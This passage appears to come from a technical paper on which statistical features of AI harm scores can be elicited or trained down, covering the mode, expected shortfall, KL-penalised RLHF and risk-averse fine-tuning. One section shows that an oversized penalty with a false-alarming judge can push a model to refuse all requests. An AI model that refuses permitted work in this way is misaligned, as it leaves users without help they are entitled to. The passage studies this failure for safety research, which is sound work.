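If a harm score is continuous, like money lost, each exact value has probability zero, so statisticians define the mode as the highest point of the probability density. The mode has convex level sets, because if two densities both peak at $t$, so does any mixture of them. Heinrich nevertheless proved in 2014 that no loss function elicits the mode.

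Heinrich's proof uses densities with very narrow peaks. Suppose a model's harm scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except that one output in a million has a score in an interval of width $10^{-7}$ near 1000. The density is about 10 in that interval and about 1 between 0 and 1, so the mode is near 1000. A sample of 100,000 outputs would probably contain no scores near 1000.

The mode is not elicitable even without such spikes, which are rare in real data. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) prove this in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* for distributions whose densities are continuous and have a single peak. Suppose that a loss $L$ did elicit the mode, and take two reports $x_1<x_2$.

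1. Consider the flat distribution on an interval that contains both reports. Single-peaked densities with their peak at $x_1$ can come as close to it as we like, and for these $x_1$ has the lower expected loss. The same is true of densities with their peak at $x_2$, for which $x_2$ has the lower expected loss. In the limit, the two reports must tie on the flat distribution.
2. This tie holds for every such interval. If we extend the interval a little further above $x_2$, the total losses of the two reports must increase by the same amount. The reports therefore have the same loss for outcomes above $x_2$, and by the same argument for outcomes below $x_1$.
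3. It follows that for any outcome $y$, all reports below $y$ share one loss, $A(y)$, and all reports above $y$ share another, $B(y)$. On the flat distribution between $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first report's expected loss is the average of $A$ and the second's is the average of $B$. These tie on every interval, so $A$ and $B$ are equal.

The loss therefore doesn't depend on the report, except possibly on a set of outcomes with probability zero, so it can't elicit the mode. Steinwart and colleagues' theorem that convex level sets are sufficient for elicitation doesn't apply, because the mode isn't continuous. A tiny change to a nearly flat density can move its peak a long way.

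*On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) proves that no finite list of elicitable and identifiable numbers determines the mode. For a list of $k$ numbers, the proof uses a density made of at least $k+2$ separate bumps of nearly equal height. The list imposes $k$ linear equations on the heights, so the heights can still change in at least two independent directions without changing the list. One direction only rescales all the bumps, but moving along another makes a different bump the highest.

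Their result holds even for mixtures of normal distributions. In 2024, Frongillo and Waggoner listed the mode's elicitation complexity for densities with a single peak as an open problem.

### Approximating the mode with intervals

Although the mode isn't elicitable, it is a limit of features that are. Consider a loss of 1 if the output's score is more than $\varepsilon$ away from the report and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is

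$$1-P(|Y-r|\le\varepsilon),$$

so the best report is the midpoint of the interval of width $2\varepsilon$ that contains the most probability. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this midpoint approaches the mode. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, call such a feature asymptotically elicitable.

They used a smoothed version of this loss to analyze nearly 4,000 answers to a survey in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked people what they would be earning in four months. The answers were consistent with people reporting the most likely outcome, but not with people reporting their mean or median. If experts answered in the same way when a safety team asked them how much harm to expect from an output of Model A, they would say 0.

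A narrower interval approximates the mode better in theory but contains fewer outputs. Dearborn and Frongillo describe a simulation by Heinrich using a density with two peaks, one slightly higher than the other. Heinrich tried six interval widths, with 1,000 trials each. The estimate was closer to the true mode than to the lower peak in at most 438 of the 1,000 trials at any width, and the narrowest intervals did worse. For harm scores, a developer may do better to choose a width that matters in practice and treat the midpoint as the target.

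### The most likely of finitely many outputs

When there are finitely many possible outputs, reporting the mode minimizes the expected 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the report equals the output and 1 otherwise. The expected loss of reporting $r$ is $1-p(r)$, which is lowest when $r$ is the most probable output.

As with the median, whether a loss can elicit the mode depends on how we treat ties. The 0-1 loss elicits the mode if we count every output tied for the highest probability as a mode. If we add a rule that picks just one of them, no loss elicits it. Brehmer and Strokorb's result that a feature with finitely many values isn't elicitable unless it is constant applies only to the second case.

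*When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* (Gneiting, 2017) proves, under some assumptions about the penalties, that the 0-1 loss is also essentially the only loss that trains a model to give the mode when there are more than two categories. Weighting some mistakes more heavily changes the target, just as a larger penalty for a wrong "never" lowered the threshold for a yes-or-no verdict.

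For whole texts, the 0-1 loss is nearly useless as a training signal. In the coin example, even the best report has an expected loss only $6.5\times10^{-23}$ below 1. The loss also changes in jumps, so its slope can't guide an optimizer. Machine learning researchers therefore train with a smooth convex loss and convert the result into a choice of output. To work for every distribution over $n$ outcomes, this method needs a predictor that produces at least $n-1$ numbers.

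*Trading Off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode* (Nueve, Kimpara and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a method for predicting the most likely outcome uses fewer dimensions. Each outcome is a corner of a geometric shape. The predictor learns a point by minimizing squared distance, and the prediction is the corner nearest to that point. Suppose six outcomes are the corners of a regular hexagon, and the two corners next to a third each have probability 1/2. The best point is halfway between those two, and the nearest corner is the third, so the method predicts an outcome that has probability zero.

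Nueve and colleagues prove that with fewer than $n-1$ dimensions, every such arrangement selects a zero-probability outcome for some distribution. They also show that the method finds the mode when one outcome is sufficiently probable, so the errors arise when the predictor is uncertain. A model that learns all the probabilities with log loss avoids the problem, because it can select the largest afterwards.

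### Consensus outputs

A developer may want one output that represents what the model usually writes, without requiring it to be the most probable. We can choose a measure of dissimilarity $d(r,y)$ between texts and look for the output with the lowest expected dissimilarity to a random output:

$$r^*=\arg\min_r E[d(r,Y)].$$

Minimum Bayes risk decoding selects the output with the lowest expected dissimilarity $d$ to the model's other outputs. In practice, one draws several outputs, compares each with the others and keeps the one with the lowest average dissimilarity. If ties are allowed, this "consensus" output is elicitable by construction, because it is defined as the minimizer of an expected loss. When $d$ is the 0-1 loss, the consensus is the mode. If the 0-1 loss compares only the final answers of math solutions, the consensus is a majority vote.

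The consensus output depends heavily on $d$. For the coin, suppose $d$ is the number of positions in which two sequences differ. Heads is the best choice in each position, so the consensus output is all heads, which differs from a sampled sequence in 40 positions on average. A sequence with 60 heads differs in 48 on average. If $d$ is instead the difference in the number of heads, every sequence with 60 heads is a consensus output.

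A consensus can be an output that the model never produces. Suppose a model writes 110, 101 or 011 with equal probability. Each position is a 1 in two of the three outputs, so the sequence that differs from the model's outputs in the fewest positions on average is 111, which the model never writes. Nueve and colleagues warn that losses of this kind can force such errors. Choosing the consensus only from sampled outputs prevents them.

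### How preference training narrows the distribution

Log loss trains a model's whole distribution and doesn't select typical or most likely outputs, so developers make that choice at decoding. Sampling at temperature 1 usually gives typical outputs, and lower temperatures shift the outputs toward the most likely tokens. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time at temperature 1, it lands heads 69% of the time at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1.

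Training after pretraining can have a similar effect by changing the distribution itself. It often has three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and reinforcement learning.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity at each stage for 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released the intermediate versions. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks at temperature 0.6 and measured how much the answers to each prompt differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

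| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of different answers among 16 samples fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The wording stayed as varied or became more varied, so the models were expressing fewer ideas in different words. Part of the lost diversity came from removing wrong answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the lost diversity on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following instructions.

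Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in one benchmark, all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning. Results from Karouzos and colleagues suggest that differences in training data explain part of the disagreement. The Think version, which learned from the outputs of only two other models, lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, while the Instruct version, which learned from more varied sources, lost more in DPO. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's diversity toward that of the target data.

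Some of the narrowing may already be latent in the pretrained model. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained Llama-3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. In one version, the training data also included a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. When they asked that version for 100 metaphors about time, 48 compared time to a river. Training on a single example of a metaphor the model was already likely to produce raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. A single example of an implausible metaphor had no such effect, but five to seven copies of one did.

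Researchers have proposed several explanations for why preference training narrows outputs. Human raters tend to prefer answers that were already likely under the pretrained model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, which discourages large departures from the model's starting distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss to maximizing average reward and argues that the KL penalty counteracts it.

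A model with less diverse outputs can also produce better ones. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compared the pretrained Llama-3-8B with the version trained to follow instructions. The pretrained model's outputs were 3.15 times as diverse, but the instruction-trained model's outputs scored 5.95 times as high on quality.

### What a harmless most likely answer leaves open

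If the most likely answer is harmless and has probability $m$, we can conclude only that the harm rate is at most $1-m$. This bound is informative when the model has only a few possible answers. For long texts, $m$ is usually so small that the bound is almost 100%.

Suppose a model writes answers of 100 sentences, and each sentence independently has a 1% chance of being harmful. If the most likely version of every sentence is harmless, the most likely answer is harmless too, but 63% of sampled answers contain at least one harmful sentence. A test with greedy decoding can therefore miss harm that appears in repeated sampling, as it did for the models that Angell and colleagues tested. Such a test can also overstate harm, because a model's most likely answer can be a harmful one that it gives only once in a trillion samples.

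Preference training makes a model's most likely answer more representative of its outputs, but not representative enough to rely on. Yang and colleagues measure a model's "branching factor", the effective number of choices for each next token. In Llama models, it was 2 to 5 times lower after training to follow instructions, and in some cases it fell from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Even if it were 1.2 for every token, a 100-token answer would have about $1.2^{100}$, or 83 million, effective alternatives.

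A low diversity score doesn't rule out rare harmful answers. If 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful, a sample of 16 answers contains no harmful ones 85% of the time. Even in a large sample, answers that occur one time in a thousand appear in only about 0.2% of the pairwise comparisons, so they barely affect the average difference between answers.

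## Measuring a feature versus changing the model's behavior

A monitor measures a behavior distribution that stays fixed. When developers train the model, the distribution changes, and elicitability no longer determines what training can achieve. Expected shortfall is straightforward to lower by training, even though no loss elicits it on its own. The 99% quantile has a simple loss but is awkward to lower.

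### Why a fixed loss per output can't favor a particular mix

Suppose each output $y$ has a loss $\ell(y)$ that the developer sets in advance, such as its harm score. The policy's objective is its average loss,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ell(y).$$

This objective is linear in the policy, so its value for a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of its values for each. Models A and B have the same mean harm, so training on this objective doesn't favor either model or any mixture of the two.

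$J$ is a weighted average of the outputs' losses, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. A policy that always gives the same lowest-loss output reaches that minimum, so it is optimal. A policy that mixes outputs is optimal only if every output in the mix has the lowest loss.

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer "heads" half the time when someone asks it to toss a coin. If "heads" has a lower loss than "tails", the best policy always answers "heads". If the losses are equal, every proportion of heads has the same expected loss. No choice of the two losses makes an even split the only optimum. Pretraining doesn't have this problem because log loss, $-\ln\pi(y)$, depends on the probability that the model gives to the output.

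The most common way to train a policy for good behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on human comparisons of answers and then train the policy to earn a high average reward. A variant called Safe RLHF uses a separate model to assign each answer a cost for harmfulness, and it limits the average cost. If the limit on mean harm is 1.1, Models A and B both satisfy it. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects that very safe answers can offset harmful ones in such an average. Cost models can give safe answers negative costs, so nine answers with cost −1 can fully offset one with cost 9.

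### Lowering a feature that no loss elicits

To elicit a feature, we need a loss whose minimizer is the feature. To lower a feature by training, we only need an objective that is equal to it. Frongillo and Kash study features of a suitable kind, called Bayes risks. A Bayes risk is the lowest expected loss that any report can reach. The variance is the Bayes risk of squared loss:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\pi)=\min_a E_\pi[(Y-a)^2].$$

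The policy with the lowest variance therefore minimizes $E_\pi[(Y-a)^2]$ over the policy and the auxiliary number $a$ together. With $a$ fixed, $(y-a)^2$ is an ordinary loss per output, so reinforcement learning can lower its average. The developer then resets $a$ to the policy's new mean and repeats. If the policy step lowers the average loss, the variance falls, because resetting $a$ cannot raise that average.

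Starting from Model A, the developer sets $a=1.019$. The average squared loss is then 998.98 for Model A and 0 for Model B, so training favors Model B, although both have the same mean harm.

A model with low variance can still be unsafe. If every output has a harm score of 1000, the variance is 0. The result of training can also depend on how the model behaves at the start. Suppose a model scores 0 in 60% of outputs and 1 in the rest. Its mean is 0.4, so a score of 0 has a loss of 0.16 and a score of 1 has a loss of 0.36, and training makes the model always score 0. If the model instead started with a score of 1 in 60% of outputs, the same procedure would make it always score 1.

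Expected shortfall has the same structure, because Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula makes it the minimum of an expected loss over a threshold $v$:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{ES}_\alpha(\pi)=\min_{\pi,\,v}\;E_\pi\!\left[v+\frac{\max(Y-v,0)}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

At the 99% level, the best threshold for Model A is $v=1$. The loss inside the brackets is then 1 for an output with harm 0 or 1, and 99,901 for a catastrophe. Model A's average loss is 100.9, and Model B's is 2.9, so training favors Model B. Resetting $v$ to 1.019 lowers Model B's average loss to its true shortfall of 1.019.

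A monitor could exploit its objective by choosing a $v$ that makes the loss easy to predict. That conflict doesn't arise here because the threshold and the policy are both chosen to lower the same average.

The method doesn't apply directly to the 99% quantile, because the quantile is the threshold $v$ that minimizes the average loss, not the average loss at that threshold. A developer can instead choose a target $c$ and reduce how often outputs score above it. Once fewer than 1% of outputs do, the 99% quantile is at most $c$.

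### Why raising such a feature is harder

To raise a Bayes risk instead of lowering it, we have to train the policy to increase the average loss while adjusting the auxiliary number to decrease it. This turns a single minimization into a max-min problem, and alternating between the two steps can cycle without converging.

If a model's outputs score either 0 or 1, the variance of the scores is highest, at 0.25, when they are evenly split. If 40% of outputs currently score 1, the developer sets $a=0.4$, and the squared loss is 0.16 for a score of 0 and 0.36 for a score of 1. Maximizing the average loss then moves the policy toward always scoring 1, where the true variance is zero. When the developer resets $a$ to 1, a score of 0 has the higher loss, so the policy moves toward always scoring 0. Even at the correct value, $a=0.5$, both scores have the same loss, so training on it doesn't keep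 the policy at an even split.

A minimum of linear functions is concave, so in the space of all policies, every local maximum is also a global maximum. Taking small steps, or averaging the policies from successive rounds, can help find it. But a developer can't simply keep reducing a single number, as they can in the joint minimization.

Developers sometimes want to raise a feature of this kind. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers raising the average reward of a generative model's worst outputs to avoid failures, and raising the average reward of its best outputs to look for novel ones. If we count harm as negative reward, the first goal is the same as lowering expected shortfall, so the policy and the threshold can be optimized jointly. The second goal requires the policy to maximize the same quantity that the threshold minimizes.

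To change some features, training has to lower one Bayes risk while raising another. Frongillo and Kash discuss one example, "range value at risk", which is the average of the quantiles between two levels and so ignores the most extreme outputs. It is a difference of two Bayes risks, so to lower it, training has to lower one expected shortfall while raising another.

### The training loop for expected shortfall

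In its simplest form, training to lower expected shortfall repeats these steps:

1. Sample a batch of outputs from the current policy and score them.
2. Sort the scores and set $v$ to the sample's $\alpha$ quantile.
3. Make each output above $v$ less likely, in proportion to how far its score exceeds $v$.

The third step follows the slope of expected shortfall in the model's parameters $\theta$,

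$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{ES}_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E_\pi\big[\max(Y-v,0)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi(Y)\big],$$

where $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi(y)$ is the change in parameters that most quickly raises the probability of output $y$. (Here $\pi(Y)$ is the probability of the sampled output whose score is $Y$.) The quantile also moves as the policy changes, but we can ignore this because the expected loss is flat in $v$ at the quantile.

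Most of the batch contributes nothing to this slope. At the 99% level, a batch of 128 outputs contains one or two from the worst 1%, and a batch from Model A has only a 12% chance of containing a catastrophe.

Training only on the worst outputs can also stall. Suppose training has replaced all of Model A's catastrophes with outputs of harm 1, so that 2% of outputs score 1 and the rest score 0. The worst 1% all score 1, so expected shortfall stays at 1 until fewer than 1% of outputs score 1. Until then, no output scores above $v=1$, so the slope is zero.

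Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, help the policy learn what good outputs look like before it trains on bad ones. They start from a model fine-tuned on good examples and use whole batches for the first iterations. They then gradually discard the better outputs until each update uses only the worst 20% or 40% of its batch.

Liu and colleagues instead train a second, small network to predict the threshold for each prompt, and update it together with the policy. They prove that this converges to a point where the objective is flat, which may not be the best policy.

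The two methods also average over prompts differently. Chaudhary and colleagues take one answer to each of many prompts and select the worst of the whole batch. The objective that Liu and colleagues use is the expected shortfall for each prompt separately, averaged over prompts. To see the difference, imagine 1,000 prompts that are equally common and two models:

| | Shortfall of the worst 1%, all answers pooled | Shortfall per prompt, then averaged |
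|---|---|---|
| Every prompt leads to harm 1000 with probability 0.1% | 100 | 100 |
| One prompt always leads to harm 1000, the others never do | 100 | 1 |

Both models cause catastrophes at the same overall rate, but the per-prompt objective makes the second model look a hundred times safer, because a prompt on which the model always fails counts as one prompt in a thousand.

### What the KL penalty does

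In practice, RLHF doesn't use a purely linear objective. Developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty keeps the text fluent and makes it harder for the policy to exploit errors in the reward model. It is a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=E_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(Y)}{\pi_0(Y)}\right],$$

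which is zero when the policies are equal and positive otherwise. The full objective is to minimize $E_\pi[\ell(Y)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$.

We can find the optimum exactly. Define a new distribution by multiplying each output's reference probability by $e^{-\ell(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{-\ell(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{-\ell(y)/\beta}.$$

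Putting both terms of the objective under one logarithm gives

$$E_\pi[\ell(Y)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\beta\ln Z.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL term is lowest only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimum is unique and generally spreads probability over multiple outputs. In the coin example, if the reference model answers "heads" 90% of the time, a loss that is $\beta\ln 9$ (about $2.2\beta$) higher for "heads" than for "tails" makes an even split the only optimum.

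Suppose the reference model gives a catastrophic output with probability $10^{-4}$. If that output has a loss of $10\beta$ and all others have a loss of zero, its probability at the optimum is about $10^{-4}\times e^{-10}$, or $4.5\times10^{-9}$. Each additional $2.3\beta$ of loss divides the probability by ten. No finite loss makes the probability zero, so the worst output the model can give stays the same.

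With the penalty, two models that have the same mean harm, such as Models A and B, can also end up very different after training on it. Suppose each model is its own reference model, the loss is the harm score, and $\beta=100$. The optimum for Model A cuts its catastrophe rate from one in a thousand to about 4.5 in a hundred million, and its mean harm from 1.019 to 0.019. Model B doesn't change, because it has no other outputs to shift toward.

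The same formula applies when the objective is expected shortfall. For a fixed threshold $v$, the loss is the same for all outputs that score $v$ or less, so the optimum keeps them in their original proportions and shifts probability away from the outputs above $v$.

### Would a large enough penalty make the mean sufficient?

These results suggest an objection to using expected shortfall at all. If catastrophes matter so much, a developer could give them a very large loss and minimize the ordinary mean. The idea is old. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that in 1972 Ronald Howard and James Matheson formulated a general way to transform rewards for risk-sensitive decisions.

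In theory the objection is right, at least for catastrophes that the developer can recognize. With a KL penalty, a modest increase in the loss reduces the catastrophe rate enormously. Without one, a theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar guarantee. The training objective is the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds a limit. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, choosing $\lambda\ge R/\varepsilon$ guarantees that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. A policy within the limit has no penalty, and exceeding the limit can gain at most $R$ in reward, so the best policy's penalty is at most $R$. If a catastrophe has cost 1, any other output has cost 0 and the limit is zero, this bounds the catastrophe rate. A bound of one in a million requires $\lambda=1{,}000{,}000\,R$.

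The theorem describes the best policy, which may differ from the one that training finds. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed $\lambda$ in practice. They also stress that their guarantee concerns an average, because enforcing a limit on every output would make the optimization brittle.

Training estimates its updates from samples, and a larger penalty doesn't make those estimates more precise. Suppose catastrophes occur at rate $\varepsilon$ and have loss $M$. In a sample of $N$ outputs, catastrophes add $M\varepsilon$ to the average loss in expectation, with a standard error of about $M\sqrt{\varepsilon/N}$. The standard error is therefore about $1/\sqrt{N\varepsilon}$ times the expected contribution, whatever the size of $M$. For a rate of $10^{-4}$ and a batch of 128, it is about nine times as large. Nearly 99% of batches contain no catastrophe, and the rest produce huge updates.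 Training software often caps the size of each update, so a penalty ten times larger may have no extra effect. Expected shortfall doesn't solve this problem, since it relies on the same rare samples.

Some developers, such as Chaudhary and colleagues, adjust $\beta$ automatically to keep the KL divergence near a target. If they multiply every loss by ten, the policy starts to move further from the reference, and the automatic adjustment raises $\beta$ to compensate. Only the relative sizes of the losses then matter, so developers have to decide how much worse a catastrophe is than an ordinary bad answer.

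That decision is hard when the severities are unknown. A penalty chosen for familiar kinds of harm may be too small for a new kind, and once a model has stopped producing the outputs with a large penalty, training puts little weight on the next worst. With expected shortfall, the threshold falls as the model improves, so training continues on whatever is now the worst 1%. Both approaches still depend on the judge to recognize harm.

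A very large penalty can also make a model too cautious, because it increases the effect of the judge's false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and the penalty for a flag is a million times the reward for a helpful answer. The expected penalty for a harmless answer is then 100 times its reward. If the judge never flags refusals, a model that always refuses scores better than one that answers, unless training can teach the model to avoid only the answers that the judge flags.

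Judges do make such errors, sometimes even on refusals. Pandit and colleagues describe a case where a user asks for help obtaining sensitive information from government databases. The model refuses, calling social engineering dangerous and unethical, and the Safe RLHF cost model rates this refusal as unsafe, with a score of 0.70. They blame sensitivity to keywords and the practice of training cost models on comparisons. When the cost model compares two harmless answers, it must score one as worse. Five answers provide ten pairwise comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

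Expected shortfall also puts falsely flagged answers into the tail, but it limits how much they count. At the 99% level, it weights an output's excess over the threshold at most 100 times as heavily as the mean does. A large penalty is simpler if the developer trusts the judge and can put a number on the worst harms. Otherwise, expected shortfall is a more moderate way to emphasize bad outputs.

### Comparing the whole distribution with a reference model

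Another option is to require that the trained model be no worse than the reference model at any level of harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that every quantile of the trained model's cost is at or below the same quantile for the reference model. If this holds, the trained model's expected shortfall is also no worse than the reference model's at every level.

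Few pairs of models satisfy such a strict condition, so Chittepu and colleagues replace it with a total. At each quantile level $u$, they take the amount by which the trained model's cost is lower than the reference model's, and count it as zero if the cost is higher:

$$\int_0^1\max\big(q^{\text{ref}}_u-q^{\text{trained}}_u,\,0\big)\,du\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

They require this total to be at least $\kappa$. On the BeaverTails dataset, their method produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF and was competitive on helpfulness. It also did better on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that they hadn't trained on.

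However, the relaxed condition can miss the failures that dominance would rule out. Suppose training produces Model A, and Model B is the reference. Model A has lower harm than Model B at every quantile level up to 99.9%, so its total is 0.999. A model that is always harmless would get 1.019. Model A gets 98% of that total, and its catastrophes don't count against it.

Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version that weights the quantile levels. If all the weight is on the worst 1%, Model A's weighted average improvement is 0.017, compared with 1.019 for the harmless model. So tail weights make the condition much harder for Model A to satisfy, although its catastrophes still count as zero rather than as a deterioration.

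### Experiments with tail-focused fine-tuning

Chaudhary and colleagues compared their risk-averse method with ordinary RLHF on three tasks. In one, a model completes a movie review from IMDB and earns a higher reward for more positive text. In the other two, it continues Wikipedia discussion comments from the Jigsaw dataset or sentences from web pages in the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, and earns a higher reward for less toxic text. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and repeated the movie task with the larger GPT-J.

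On movie reviews with very negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The difference is uncertain because the scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 across three training runs. On the most toxic prompts, risk-averse training raised the score from 1.69 to 2.06 for Jigsaw and from 2.56 to 2.83 for RealToxicityPrompts, with much less variation between runs.

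Average reward over all prompts rose from 4.29 to 4.58 on RealToxicityPrompts, and from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J on movie reviews, in one run each. Fluency, which Chaudhary and colleagues measured by perplexity, declined. Perplexity is higher when a model gives less probability to a fixed set of texts, here positive reviews. For GPT-2 it rose from 44.3 to 47.4. In a separate comparison, narrowing the focus from the worst 40% of outputs to the worst 20% raised average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Some of the improvement may therefore come from moving further from the reference model.

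These tail scores are averages over the hardest prompts, so they don't show how bad the worst of many answers to the same prompt would be. Liu and colleagues measured that by drawing 64 answers to each prompt and averaging the scores of the worst ones. Their tasks included movie reviews, RealToxicityPrompts and a set of requests covering 19 categories of harm. The table compares models they trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method on either the worst 10% or the worst 90% of outputs. Higher scores are better.

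| Task and model | Answers scored | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, Pythia-70M | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B | Worst 20% | 8.59 | 5.68 |
| | Worst 80% | 9.25 | 8.86 |
| Toxicity, Pythia-70M | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Movie reviews, Pythia-70M | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
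| | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Focusing on the worst outputs improved the tail in every case. The score on the worst 80% of answers roughly indicates the effect on average reward. By this measure, the tail-focused models did slightly better on harmful requests and toxicity, but on movie reviews the score fell from 0.89 to 0.79. That fall is uncertain because results on movie reviews varied by about 0.25 between runs, though a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, showed the same pattern. Focusing on the worst outputs can therefore lower average performance, by an amount that depends on the task.

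Liu and colleagues' method trains a single model that takes the tail level as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it should be. It performed about as well as separate models trained for each level. When they changed the setting from the worst 16% to the worst 46%, the average score of the worst 20% of answers to harmful requests fell from 8.55 to 6.12. In one example, a user asked Pythia-2.8B how to make a poison to kill their boss. The model refused at both the 20% and 80% settings. At 20% it suggested seeking legal advice, but at 80% it added that people should make lethal poisons only under the supervision of a licensed professional.

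In these experiments, the most extreme setting Liu and colleagues trained on was the worst 10% of a model's answers. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 times, a sample of 64 answers has a 0.6% chance of containing one. The experiments are good evidence that training can improve the worst tenth of a model's answers, but they don't test whether it can remove rare catastrophic answers.

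### Features that work for agents acting over many steps

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and its harm score may be a sum over all of them. Many reinforcement learning methods use dynamic programming, which works backwards, computing a feature of the total future harm in each situation from the same feature in the situations that could come next. This works for the mean because the expected future harm in a situation is the expected harm of the next step plus the average expected future harm of the situations that could follow.

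It doesn't work for expected shortfall, even if we also keep track of the quantile. Suppose an agent is equally likely to move to situation S or situation T, and consider the worst half of outcomes. In T, the future harm is always 10, so the median and the shortfall are both 10. In S, the median is 0 and the shortfall is 80, which is possible in more than one way:

- If S has harm 100 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, the shortfall before the move is 46.
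- If S has harm 400 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the shortfall before the move is 49.

The medians and shortfalls of S and T are the same in both cases, so they can't determine the answer.

*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) shows that when later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the only finite lists of expected values that dynamic programming can compute exactly are those equivalent to the first several moments, $E[Y]$, $E[Y^2]$ and so on. A developer can therefore use dynamic programming to compute an agent's variance by tracking the first two moments.

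Choosing the best actions is harder than evaluating a fixed policy. Suppose an agent wants to minimize the expected square of its total harm and must choose between a certain harm of 3 and an even chance of 0 or 5. If it has caused no harm so far, the certain option is better, with an expected square of 9 against 12.5 for the gamble. If it has already caused harm of 10, the gamble is better, with 162.5 against 169. Because the best action depends on past harm, working backwards from future outcomes isn't enough to find it.

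Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that for tasks of fixed length without discounting, dynamic programming can exactly optimize only the mean and features of the form

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln E\big[e^{\lambda Y}\big].$$

These exponential features work because past harm $c$ only multiplies the expectation by $e^{\lambda c}$, which doesn't affect the choice between actions. For positive $\lambda$, they also give extra weight to catastrophes. At $\lambda=0.01$, the feature is about 314 for Model A and 1.019 for Model B. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the feature approaches the mean, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the worst case. For each finite $\lambda$, it is elicitable when the expectation is finite, because it is a one-to-one function of an expected value.

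A developer can still train an agent to have a low expected shortfall. One way is to score each complete task and apply the training loop to those scores, without dynamic programming. Another is to include the harm so far in the agent's description of its situation. For a fixed threshold $v$, the amount by which the total harm exceeds $v$ is then an ordinary penalty at the end of the task, and dynamic programming can minimize its mean. The developer adjusts $v$ between rounds, as in the joint minimization for single outputs.

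## Losses computed on several outputs at once

The losses in the earlier sections score one output at a time. A developer can also sample a model repeatedly on the same prompt and compute a loss on several outputs together. Such losses elicit the variance and other features that no one-output loss can elicit. Developers already train language models on objectives of this kind. But no fixed number of outputs is enough to elicit the worst case.

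### What a second output adds

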